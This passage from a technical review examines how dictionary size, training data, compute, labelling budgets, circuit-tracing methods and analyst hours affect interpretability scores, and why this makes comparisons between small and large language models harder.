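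Of 141 latents, 17 passed, meaning that the judge found the intruder at least half the time (guessing would succeed one time in five). That is 8.3 evaluations per passing latent. The next analysis included only latents that also appeared in two other dictionaries, trained from different random starting points. There were 17 of these and nine passed, or 1.9 evaluations per passing latent. The language-model cost per passing latent was 5.2 times lower.

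The filter also discarded eight of the 17 useful latents, including four of the five that marked functional sites in proteins, arguably the ones a biologist would most want. It needs two extra dictionaries, which Jedryszek and Crook say would probably cost more to train than the filter saved on a panel this small.

A simpler filter did better. It kept latents that activate mostly on a single amino acid, and it recovered 14 of the 17 at 1.8 evaluations each without any extra dictionaries. But the judge seems to have relied on much the same cue. A rule based only on which amino acids were present picked the intruder 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the judge at 34.3%. The filter may therefore be good at predicting what this judge will approve, which is less valuable than finding latents that matter. Jedryszek and Crook also devised it after seeing the results on these same latents,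 so it needs testing on new ones.

Using too little compute for each evaluation can make it worthless. When the judge was limited to 16 tokens per answer, it was right on 17% of control cases with known answers, no better than guessing. With 512 tokens, it was right on 97%. A comparison of the share of interpretable latents in a small and a large model has to use the same filter and answer length for both, or it will mostly measure differences in those settings.

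### Tracing with one run per connection

Each label describes one latent. To explain why a model answers "Arthur", we also need to know which parts of the network influenced one another.

The most direct method is *activation patching*. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version with different names. They then repeat the original run with one component's activations replaced by those from the corrupted run, and measure how far the preference for "Arthur" drops. To test a connection between two components, they change only what the second receives from the first, which takes a separate run for each candidate connection.

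The number of runs rises quickly with model size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 12 MLP blocks, for a total of 156 components and up to 12,090 pairs. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks, which form up to 13.5 million pairs. It has about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and each run takes about 560 times as much compute. Testing every pair on one prompt of the same length would take about 630,000 times as much compute for Chinchilla as for GPT-2 small (our calculation).

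Researchers automated the search in 2023 with a program that tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter. This saves human work, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that each step still takes a forward pass.

Dictionaries make the problem worse because they replace a few hundred components with hundreds of thousands of latents. Even testing active latents one at a time rather than in pairs took Chen and colleagues more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt, or roughly 200 hours on one A40 GPU for 2,000 prompts.

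Patching took more compute and was also less informative here. Changing a single latent usually had no effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy between latents. Only about 185 latents per prompt in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect, and the order of the rest was random. Patching was competitive when they kept 50 latents but hardly improved when they kept more.

### Tracing with gradients

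*Attribution patching* estimates the same effects without a separate run for each. Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, such as the preference for "Arthur" over "Ruby", and let $a_i$ be the activation of component $i$. Then

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \left(a_i^{\text{corrupted}} - a_i^{\text{original}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The bracket comes from two forward passes, one on each prompt. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every component at once, so the number of passes no longer depends on the number of candidates. The result is less accurate than patching because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, whereas patching makes a large one. A refined version reduces the error by averaging derivatives taken at several points between the two sets of activations.

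Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, work out the compute. Beyond one forward pass, which any method needs, attribution patching on a prompt of $n$ tokens takes approximately

$$12\,S\,n\,d^2(2+f) + 12\,S\,n^2\,d$$

FLOPs, where $S$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width, and $f$ the factor by which the MLP blocks widen the activations. With the usual $f = 4$, the first term is $72Sd^2$ per token, the same as in our formula for pretraining. Tracing a task over 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens therefore takes about as much compute as pretraining on 20,000 tokens, plus the extra forward pass. Developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so this is negligible for a model of any size. The second term comes from attention and grows with the square of the prompt length, but it stays smaller than the first until the prompt reaches $6d$ tokens,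 or about 21,500 in a model as wide as Gemma 2 9B.

Chen and colleagues' gradient-based methods replaced thousands of passes with a handful, but still took an eighth as long as patching, about 24 hours for the 2,000 prompts. Most of that time probably went on other parts of the procedure.

### Learned masks and regression

Attribution patching scores each component or connection separately, so it can miss parts that matter only in combination. A *learned mask* searches for the whole circuit at once. Each candidate connection gets a gate, and gradient descent adjusts the gates to close as many as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. Yin and colleagues cite work from 2024 that applied this method to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code.

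The mask needs one gate per connection and has to be trained for each task, with a forward and backward pass at every step. That is manageable for heads and MLP blocks. But with 16,384 latents in each of 26 layers, there are about 87 billion pairs of latents in different layers (our calculation), so a mask over all of them would have more than 30 times as many gates as Gemma 2 2B has parameters.

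Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, CircuitLasso, which makes no interventions. They run the model once on each of many prompts and record the activations. They then predict the latents at a later location from those at an earlier one by solving

$$\min_{A}\; \lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^{\top} Z_{\text{earlier}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Each matrix $Z$ holds the latents' activity on every prompt, and $A$ holds the strength of each connection. The second term penalises connections, so most entries of $A$ become zero and the rest form the circuit.

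The subject model's size affects only the forward passes. Fitting a connection matrix between two dictionaries takes compute proportional to the number of prompts times the square of the number of latents, so doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the compute. The number of matrices grows in proportion to depth if the analyst connects only neighbouring layers, and with the square of depth if they connect every pair of layers.

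When the units are raw activations, Yin and colleagues derive conditions under which the regression takes less compute than attribution patching. If we assume two locations per layer and a fit tolerance of 0.01, their condition for short prompts implies that regression takes less compute once prompts are longer than about 12 tokens in a 42-layer model, or about 22 tokens in an 80-layer one. These thresholds are rough because the formulas ignore constant factors.

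On 16 artificial test cases and one real task, CircuitLasso recovered circuits about as accurately as the gradient methods and in less time. Researchers can run such tests only when they already know the correct circuit. Yin and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but at that size there is no known circuit of latents to check the results against. Regression finds statistical dependence, so two latents that respond to the same cause can appear connected even when neither influences the other. The researchers accept this limitation and describe the result as a map of the strongest dependencies.

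### One backward pass per active latent

The methods above describe how a model handles a task, averaged over many prompts. An attribution graph describes a single prompt in more detail. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP blocks with a CLT and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. Latents then influence each other linearly, and the influence of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is simply

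$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the paths from $s$ to $t$. A backward pass that starts at $t$ gives its connections from every earlier latent. The whole graph needs one such pass for each active latent.

If $k$ latents are active per token, a prompt of $n$ tokens needs $kn$ passes. Each pass takes at most about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, since it doesn't update any weights. For a model with $N$ parameters, the total is therefore at most about

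$$2\,k\,N\,n^2$$

The number of latents in the dictionary affects compute only through $k$. Compute grows with the square of prompt length, because a longer prompt has more active latents and also makes each pass longer.

For Gemma 2 2B, with 5,190 active latents and a 20-token prompt, this takes about one second on an H100 chip at half its peak speed. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 235 active latents per token, it takes up to 16 minutes with a 100-token prompt and up to 26 hours with 1,000 tokens. Actual software is slower than these estimates, and Ameisen and colleagues limited their graph evaluation to 260 prompts because of the compute required. To save compute on long prompts, they start at the output and follow only the most influential latents, stopping after a set number.

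The table compares how the compute grows, assuming that width stays the same and prompts are short enough to ignore the squared attention term.

| Method | Main compute | Growth with depth | Growth with latents per layer | Growth with prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every pair | One forward pass per pair | Cubed | Squared | Linear |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | Linear | Slight | Linear |
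| Learned mask | Forward and backward passes at every training step, one gate per pair | Passes linear, gates squared | Gates squared | Linear |
| Sparse regression, all pairs of layers | One forward pass per prompt, then the fit | Fit squared | Fit squared | Forward pass linear, fit unaffected |
| Attribution graph | One backward pass per active latent | Squared if each layer has the same number active | None if the number active stays the same | Squared |

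A team with limited compute tends to patch a small model and use gradients on a large one. If the two circuits look different, the cause may be model size or the change of method, and readers can't tell which from the published circuits.

### Analyst hours

In 2023, a DeepMind team tested whether circuit analysis would work on a large model. Their study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Existing techniques, including activation patching, worked at that size and pointed to a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks.

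Working out what those heads do went less well. Some of the heads that pick the correct letter seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "third item". This explained their behavior on ordinary questions, but only partly explained it when the answers were labeled with random letters. Compute had narrowed thousands of components to a few, but people still had to interpret what those few did.

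Attribution graphs have since automated more of the work, but they do badly on this question. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model from 2024, to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent active on text following "(b)". It left out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step runs through attention, which the graphs treat as fixed. The researchers went back to investigating by hand and formed a hypothesis they describe as largely conjecture.

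*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates from the team's own experience at Anthropic of how long it takes to read a graph when the method works. A trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Experiments to check the picture can take longer. A podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries and graphs, reportedly gives a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer, though we have this only second-hand. Neither source's figures come from a timed study.

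Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By our calculations, each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours if failures take as long as successes, or one and a half to two and a half hours if analysts can recognise an unhelpful graph after ten minutes. Published case studies come from the successful quarter, so they leave out the hours spent on the other prompts.

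Analysts spend much of their reading time grouping latents. In a prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for forming the acronym, so the analyst merges them into one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They call the manual step labour-intensive and say it probably loses information.

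More compute can reduce how much an analyst has to read. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with ordinary transcoders that had the same total number of latents. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders. In the same example, the ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. This gives the analyst fewer links to follow, but it may hide steps that the subject model really performs. Two teams that report equal analyst hours may therefore have used very different amounts of compute to support them.

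Graphs are now much easier to produce than to read. In a 2025 collaboration between five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia. Reading them all at two hours each would take 14,000 hours, or seven working years (our calculation).

### What pruning leaves out

A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the parts that most influence the output before reading it.

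They take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to one. This gives a matrix $A$ of direct influences. Influence can also travel through intermediate nodes, so they add up the paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They use $B$ to find each node's total influence on the output. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total, and then keep the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. These settings typically cut the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of connections about 500-fold, but often leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

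The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary. They set these values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They show what different settings do for one prompt that asks for an acronym. *Completeness* here is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that comes from parts still in the graph.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
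|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes. If reading time is proportional to the number of nodes, a graph that took two hours to read would take more than eight.

The simplified diagrams in published case studies leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that indicate that the prompt is about mathematics.

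The analyst chooses pruning thresholds that keep the graph readable, so reading time can stay the same as models grow while the graph leaves out more. In an invented example, a small model's graph reaches a completeness of 0.70 with 55 nodes, while a large model's graph needs 200 nodes to reach 0.70 and reaches only 0.45 with the best 55. An analyst who always prunes to 55 nodes spends two hours on either graph and may report that the large model takes no longer to understand.

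No one has published completeness at a fixed number of nodes across a series of model sizes, but there are signs that graphs of larger models leave more out. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, against 10 million for the small model, and was trained on about five times as many tokens. Its reconstruction error was still higher, at 21.7% against 11.5%, and it had 235 active latents per token against 88. So Haiku's graphs start with more nodes to prune and more influence from errors, which nobody can interpret. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two CLTs were trained on different kinds of text with different sparsity settings.

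Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues likewise report that errors were often so prevalent that they kept the team from tracing important circuits. They also found that a graph's final size doesn't determine how much it explains. An analyst can get a small graph by training a very sparse dictionary or by pruning heavily. In their tests on GPT-2, combining the two worked best, using dictionaries with roughly five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should contain. Using only one method would produce a graph of the same size that takes about as long to read but captures less of the model's computation.

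## How far do scores move when only the effort changes?

The effort that goes into dictionaries, labels and circuits matters for comparisons only if more effort changes the score. Varying the effort on a single subject model tests this directly and traces part of that model's effort curve. Because the model stays the same, any change in the score comes from the analysis.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

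In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token. Those figures don't show what the extra latents added, so the researchers also tested which concepts had their own latent.

For example, they looked for Richard Feynman by giving Claude the prompt "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recording which latents were active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation for each of the five most strongly active latents, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out Feynman. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

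The researchers applied this test to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, but larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. If a concept appears with frequency $f$ per token, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for it once

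$$f \gtrsim \frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}}$$

where $n_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents, those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The measured threshold was slightly below this value for all three dictionaries. We calculated the live latents below from the reported shares of dead ones (2%, 35% and 65%).

| Latents | Live latents | Approximate frequency at which a concept gets its own latent |
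|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but reaches concepts only about 11 times rarer, because most of its latents are dead. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the three coverage curves nearly coincided. They suggest this may be connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the first. Under that pattern, if a dictionary with $n$ live latents learned the most frequent concepts first, its frequency threshold would fall as $1/n$.

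By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues point out that if a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn each latent, its training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute would then grow with the square of that number. We calculate that this dictionary would take about 7,300 times as much compute as the largest one, or about 1,500 times as much if training tokens grow at the slower rate that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4.

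Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. A low coverage score can mean that the model doesn't know a concept or that the dictionary missed it. Here the model knew the boroughs, so the gap comes from the analysis.

A larger dictionary might not find the other 40%. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can represent a concept by combining broader ones, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If Claude represents some boroughs this way, they may never get their own latents. It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the dictionary's training data or Claude's, because the two were trained on very similar text. If it depends on the dictionary's, an analyst could find more boroughs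 by training the dictionary on more text about London, without adding any latents.

More latents can also inflate a count of what the analyst has found. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Some of the added latents, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. But counting every interpretable latent would also count the ten extra San Francisco latents as new discoveries.

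### Reconstruction improves slowly with compute

Coverage is expensive to test, so most studies of effort measure reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on one layer of GPT-4 in 2024 and looked for the lowest error they could reach with each amount of compute. They fitted

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Their experiments ran from roughly a billionth of pretraining compute to a hundred-thousandth. We calculated these values from the formula:

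| Dictionary compute as a fraction of pretraining | Reconstruction error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Two teams at opposite ends of this range would report explaining 59% and 76% of the variance in the same layer of GPT-4. Someone who didn't know they had studied the same model might conclude that the second team's model was much easier to interpret.

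The returns diminish quickly. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.10 and the second by 0.07. Halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times the compute. A comparison between two models is therefore most sensitive to unequal effort when one team has used very little compute.

Gao and colleagues call this way of measuring progress "arguably unprincipled". A dictionary with more latents has more ways to combine them, so it can copy activations more accurately even if its latents are no more meaningful. Part of the fall in error may therefore not reflect better understanding.

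*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) varies the number of latents and the amount of training separately. The researchers trained dictionaries of four sizes on layer 15 of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, using three token budgets for each size and about 32 active latents per token. The table shows the best explained variance for each combination of size and budget.

| Training tokens | 16,000 latents | 32,000 latents | 64,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
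|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

From the top left to the bottom right, training compute increases by a factor of 80 and explained variance rises by 0.08. By the GPT-4 formula, the same improvement would take about 66 times the compute. In both studies, a large increase in compute brings a small improvement, but the closeness of the two factors may be a coincidence because the studies used different models, layers and dictionary settings.

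Adding latents raises explained variance more when the dictionaries are trained on more tokens. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raises it by 0.034 with the smallest number of training tokens and by 0.067 with the largest. A team that trains every dictionary on the same small number of tokens will find that adding latents hardly helps, because its larger dictionaries are undertrained.

### Equal compute can hide unequal data

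Training a dictionary takes the same compute whether it uses new activations throughout or replays a small stored set many times.

Koriagin and colleagues measured how much reusing training activations matters. They trained dictionaries of four sizes at three budgets, and for each combination they tried eight amounts of unique data, ranging from all new activations to a small set used 128 times, for a total of 96 runs.

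With 16,000 latents and 128 million training tokens, explained variance was 0.580 when the dictionary trained repeatedly on the same 1 million activations and 0.639 when every activation was new. The 0.059 difference is nearly three-quarters of the gain from the 80-fold increase in compute. Repeating the stored activations can't help a dictionary learn a concept that is absent from them.

To describe all 96 runs with one formula, the researchers converted each mixture of new and repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data. If the dictionary trains on $N$ activations in total, of which $U$ are unique, each one is repeated $R = N/U - 1$ times on average. The effective amount of data is

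$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

The constant $R^{*}$ sets how many repetitions are useful. A repeated activation is almost as good as a new one when $R$ is much smaller than $R^{*}$, but further repetition adds almost nothing when $R$ is much larger. In their fit, $R^{*}$ falls from about 24 for 16,000 latents to 8 for 128,000 (our calculation), so larger dictionaries gain less from repeating the same data.

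Explained variance (EV) then follows

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_{\infty} - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the number of latents. The first term is the ceiling, the second is the loss from having too few latents, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$ and $\beta = 0.477$. These reproduce the measurements when $D$ is in thousands of latents and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions of activations.

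The formula fits the 96 runs with a typical error of about 0.005. When the researchers fitted it only to the smallest and largest token budgets, it predicted scores at the middle budget with an error of 0.003. When they fitted it to the three smaller dictionaries, it predicted the largest dictionary's scores well at 1.28 billion tokens but less reliably at the smaller budgets, where that dictionary was undertrained. Each combination had only one run, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

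Koriagin and colleagues found that, after a certain point, more unique data improved scores little. At the largest budget, the amount needed to come within 0.005 of the best score roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size, from 20 million activations for 16,000 latents to 160 million for 128,000. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' expectation that data must grow in proportion to latents, though the amounts tested were a factor of two apart. Scores levelled off in the same way in early and late layers of Llama and in three sizes of Qwen3.

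Matching the latents and the training compute is therefore not enough when two teams compare models. If one team stores fewer unique activations because its wider model's activations take more disk space, that model will look harder to explain.

### Where does an effort curve end?

The best dictionary for Llama reached an explained variance of 0.720, which is 0.040 below the fitted ceiling of 0.760. According to the formula, about two-thirds of the remaining loss comes from too few latents and one-third from too little data. Reaching 0.750 would take about 5.5 million latents and 12 billion new activations, or roughly 400 times the compute of the best run (our calculation). This estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest dictionary, which had 128,000 latents.

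Koriagin and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU dictionary, in which each latent has a learned threshold below which it stays off. With only 32,000 latents and 640 million tokens, it passed this ceiling, scoring 0.763, compared with 0.680 for the ordinary dictionary with the same number of latents and tokens.

The likely reason is that about 100 latents were active on each token in the JumpReLU dictionary, compared with 32 in the ordinary one. More active latents make reconstruction easier but give an analyst more to read. The researchers warn that they can't separate the effect of having more active latents from the effect of the threshold itself. Either way, 0.760 is the ceiling for one type of dictionary at one sparsity level and one layer, and another method can score higher on the same model.

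The ceiling for GPT-4 is uncertain even within one study. The compute formula from Gao and colleagues levels off at an error of 0.09. Their formula for dictionaries trained to convergence levels off at 0.20 with 32 active latents, as mentioned earlier, and at about 0.16 (our calculation) with 512, the most they tested. Explained variance with unlimited effort would therefore be 0.91 by the first formula and 0.80 to 0.84 by the second. Both formulas fit the range that the researchers tested, where the constants matter less than they do in the limit. Researchers can use fitted ceilings to correct comparisons for unequal effort, but an uncertainty this large could easily exceed the difference between two models.

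### Different scores respond differently

Other measures of interpretability can change with effort quite differently from reconstruction. Koriagin and colleagues scored 24 of their dictionaries on several other tests while varying the amount of unique data. Automated interpretability scores stayed high throughout, and scores for how well a few latents could predict known properties of the text hardly changed.

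One measure, *feature absorption*, got worse with more unique data in the dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Absorption happens when a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. So a team that collected more unique data would report better reconstruction but more absorption for the same model.

Gao and colleagues also tested their GPT-4 dictionaries on 61 yes-or-no questions about text, on topics such as sentiment, language and people's occupations. For each question, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. This score improved as they trained the dictionaries. In the largest one, with 16 million latents, latents for these properties began to develop only after about 10 billion training tokens, then kept improving. A team that stopped training before then might have concluded that GPT-4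 did not represent the properties as single directions.

### A small loss in prediction can mean a large loss of compute

A dictionary can reconstruct most of the variation in a layer's activations and still lose information that affects the model's predictions. To measure this loss, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their dictionary of 16 million latents. They ran the remaining layers normally and checked how well the model predicted the next token. Its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

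This sounds much worse than the score of 98.2% that the same dictionary gets on an older measure. That measure compares the reconstruction with the result of setting all the activations at the layer to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Zeroing a whole layer severely degrades the predictions, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and even a poor reconstruction gets a good score.

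An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss is 2.00 for the original model, 12.00 with the layer set to zero, and 2.18 with the dictionary's reconstruction in its place. The dictionary then recovers 98.2% of the loss. But a good language model's loss falls very slowly as pretraining compute increases. If lowering it from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times as much compute, the reconstruction has undone the benefit of 90% of the original model's pretraining compute.

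The 10% figure also depends on effort. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries steadily reduced both reconstruction error and the damage to predictions when the number of active latents was held fixed. The GPT-4 dictionary had not converged, so more training would probably have raised the figure. But the figure is for replacing a single layer. Replacing several at once would probably do more damage, since later layers would receive activations that already contained errors.

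### More attempts at each explanation

Effort also affects the score after the dictionary or circuit is fixed. An analyst who tries several explanations for the same part of a model and keeps the best one usually gets a higher score than an analyst who tries only one.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, directly varied the number of attempts at explaining individual weights in four small language models. Two were *weight-sparse*, meaning training forced almost all their weights to zero so that each remaining weight might have a clear function. The other two were ordinary dense models.

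The researchers set each weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote short Python functions to predict where each weight matters. One function picked out the words "import" and "from" in computer code.

They then removed the weight everywhere, which raises the prediction loss, and restored it only where the function said that it mattered. The share of the extra loss that this removes is called the *recovery*. They also did the opposite and restored the weight only in the other places, to get the *inverse*. A good function has high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is

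$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and selects at most half of the positions in the text. The second condition rules out functions that score well by predicting that the weight matters almost everywhere.

The researchers tried budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 and 150 candidate functions per weight. The share of interpretable weights rose with the budget in the two sparse models and levelled off at around 100 candidates. It stayed low in the dense models at every budget.

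An invented example shows why the share rises and then flattens. Suppose that 30% of a model's weights have a simple explanation, and each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it. The other 70% have none. With $K$ attempts, the expected share of interpretable weights is

$$0.30 \times \left(1 - 0.95^{K}\right)$$

For the same model, this gives 1.5% with one attempt, 12% with ten and almost 30% with a hundred.

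A weight can also go from uninterpretable to interpretable when the analyst allows slightly more complex explanations. One weight in a sparse model helps stop the model from closing a quotation mark too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also use up to eight previous tokens, the best one scored 0.83.

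### When does the ranking survive?

The four models in this study ranked in the same order by share of interpretable weights at every candidate budget. The sparse model trained on Python code came first. A sparse model trained on short stories came second, followed by a dense model with the same architecture and training text. Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters, came last. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with three other language models moved the shares by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order.

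Scores can depend on effort even when the ranking of models does not. If one model scores higher than another at every effort budget, any comparison at equal effort will put them in the right order. A team that only wants to know which of two models is easier to interpret may therefore need only a modest budget, as long as it uses the same budget for both.

The size of the gap is less reliable, as the researchers found when they checked their explanations on new text. The table shows the share of weights that counted as interpretable under three increasingly strict tests.

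| Model | Text used to write the explanations | New text | Reliable across ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, but the first model's score is about three times the last model's in the first column and nearly 40 times in the third. The size of the sparse model's measured advantage in interpretability therefore depends heavily on how carefully the researchers tested their explanations.

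A ranking that is stable at equal effort can also change when effort is unequal, as in the invented table at the start. Changing the language model that writes the explanations moved some scores by about 30 points, more than the 25-point gap between the first and last models in the first column. Two teams that used different language models could therefore report the opposite order.

A ranking is also more likely to stay the same when the differences between models are large. Marin-Llobet and Heimersherim compared models trained in very different ways, including two designed to be interpretable. They did not compare small and large versions of the same model, whose scores may be closer together or rise at different rates as effort increases. In that case, the ranking could change with the effort budget.

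## Do larger models look harder to understand at equal effort?

A few studies have compared small and large models at equal effort, with different results. Dictionaries of the same size explain less of a larger language model. People interpret parts of large vision models about as well as parts of small ones, or slightly better. Circuits in larger language models work much like those in small ones but have more parts. Each study held something different constant, which explains some of the disagreement.

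### Dictionaries with the same number of latents

In the GPT-4 series that Gao and colleagues studied, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. They trained every dictionary with 32 active latents per token, on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through its model. They also rescaled every activation vector to length one, so a larger model could not score worse just because its activations were larger.

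Larger models may represent more features. Gao and colleagues had expected a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 to need a large number of them. But keeping 32 active latents also makes reconstruction harder as the model gets wider. The dictionary can combine only 32 directions at a time, which is half the width of a model with 64 dimensions but less than 1% of the width of a model with 4,096. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the width.

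Width could also explain why each increase in latents helped the larger models less. In the fit for GPT-4, the part of the error that depends on the number of latents $n$ falls as $n^{-a}$, where

$$a = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

and $k$ is the number of active latents. The exponent is 0.163 with 32 active latents, 0.192 with 64 and 0.221 with 128 (our calculation), so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. Suppose that what matters is $k$ relative to the width. Keeping $k$ at 32 while the models widen then has the same effect as lowering $k$ on a single model, and the exponent gets worse even if the larger models are just as orderly. OpenAI has not published the widths, so outsiders can't check this.

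The Qwen3 models allow a better check because their widths are public. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,000 latents on 1.28 billion tokens for three of these models, at a layer near the middle of each. The best explained variance was 0.796 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 for Qwen3-8B, and the value for Qwen3-4B was in between. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all the Qwen3 models were trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the amount of pretraining data does not explain the gap.

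The widths in the table come from *Qwen-Scope*. We calculated the values below them, assuming 32 active latents, the number Koriagin and colleagues used in their other runs with this type of dictionary.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.796 | 0.743 |
| Latents | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Width | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Expansion factor | about 16 | about 8 |
| Active latents as a share of width | 1.6% | 0.8% |
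| Dictionary training compute (FLOPs) | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Dictionary FLOPs per million pretraining FLOPs | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The larger model got the same number of latents and tokens as the smaller one. It got twice the compute, but less than half as much as a fraction of its pretraining compute. Its dictionary also had half the expansion factor and half the share of active latents.

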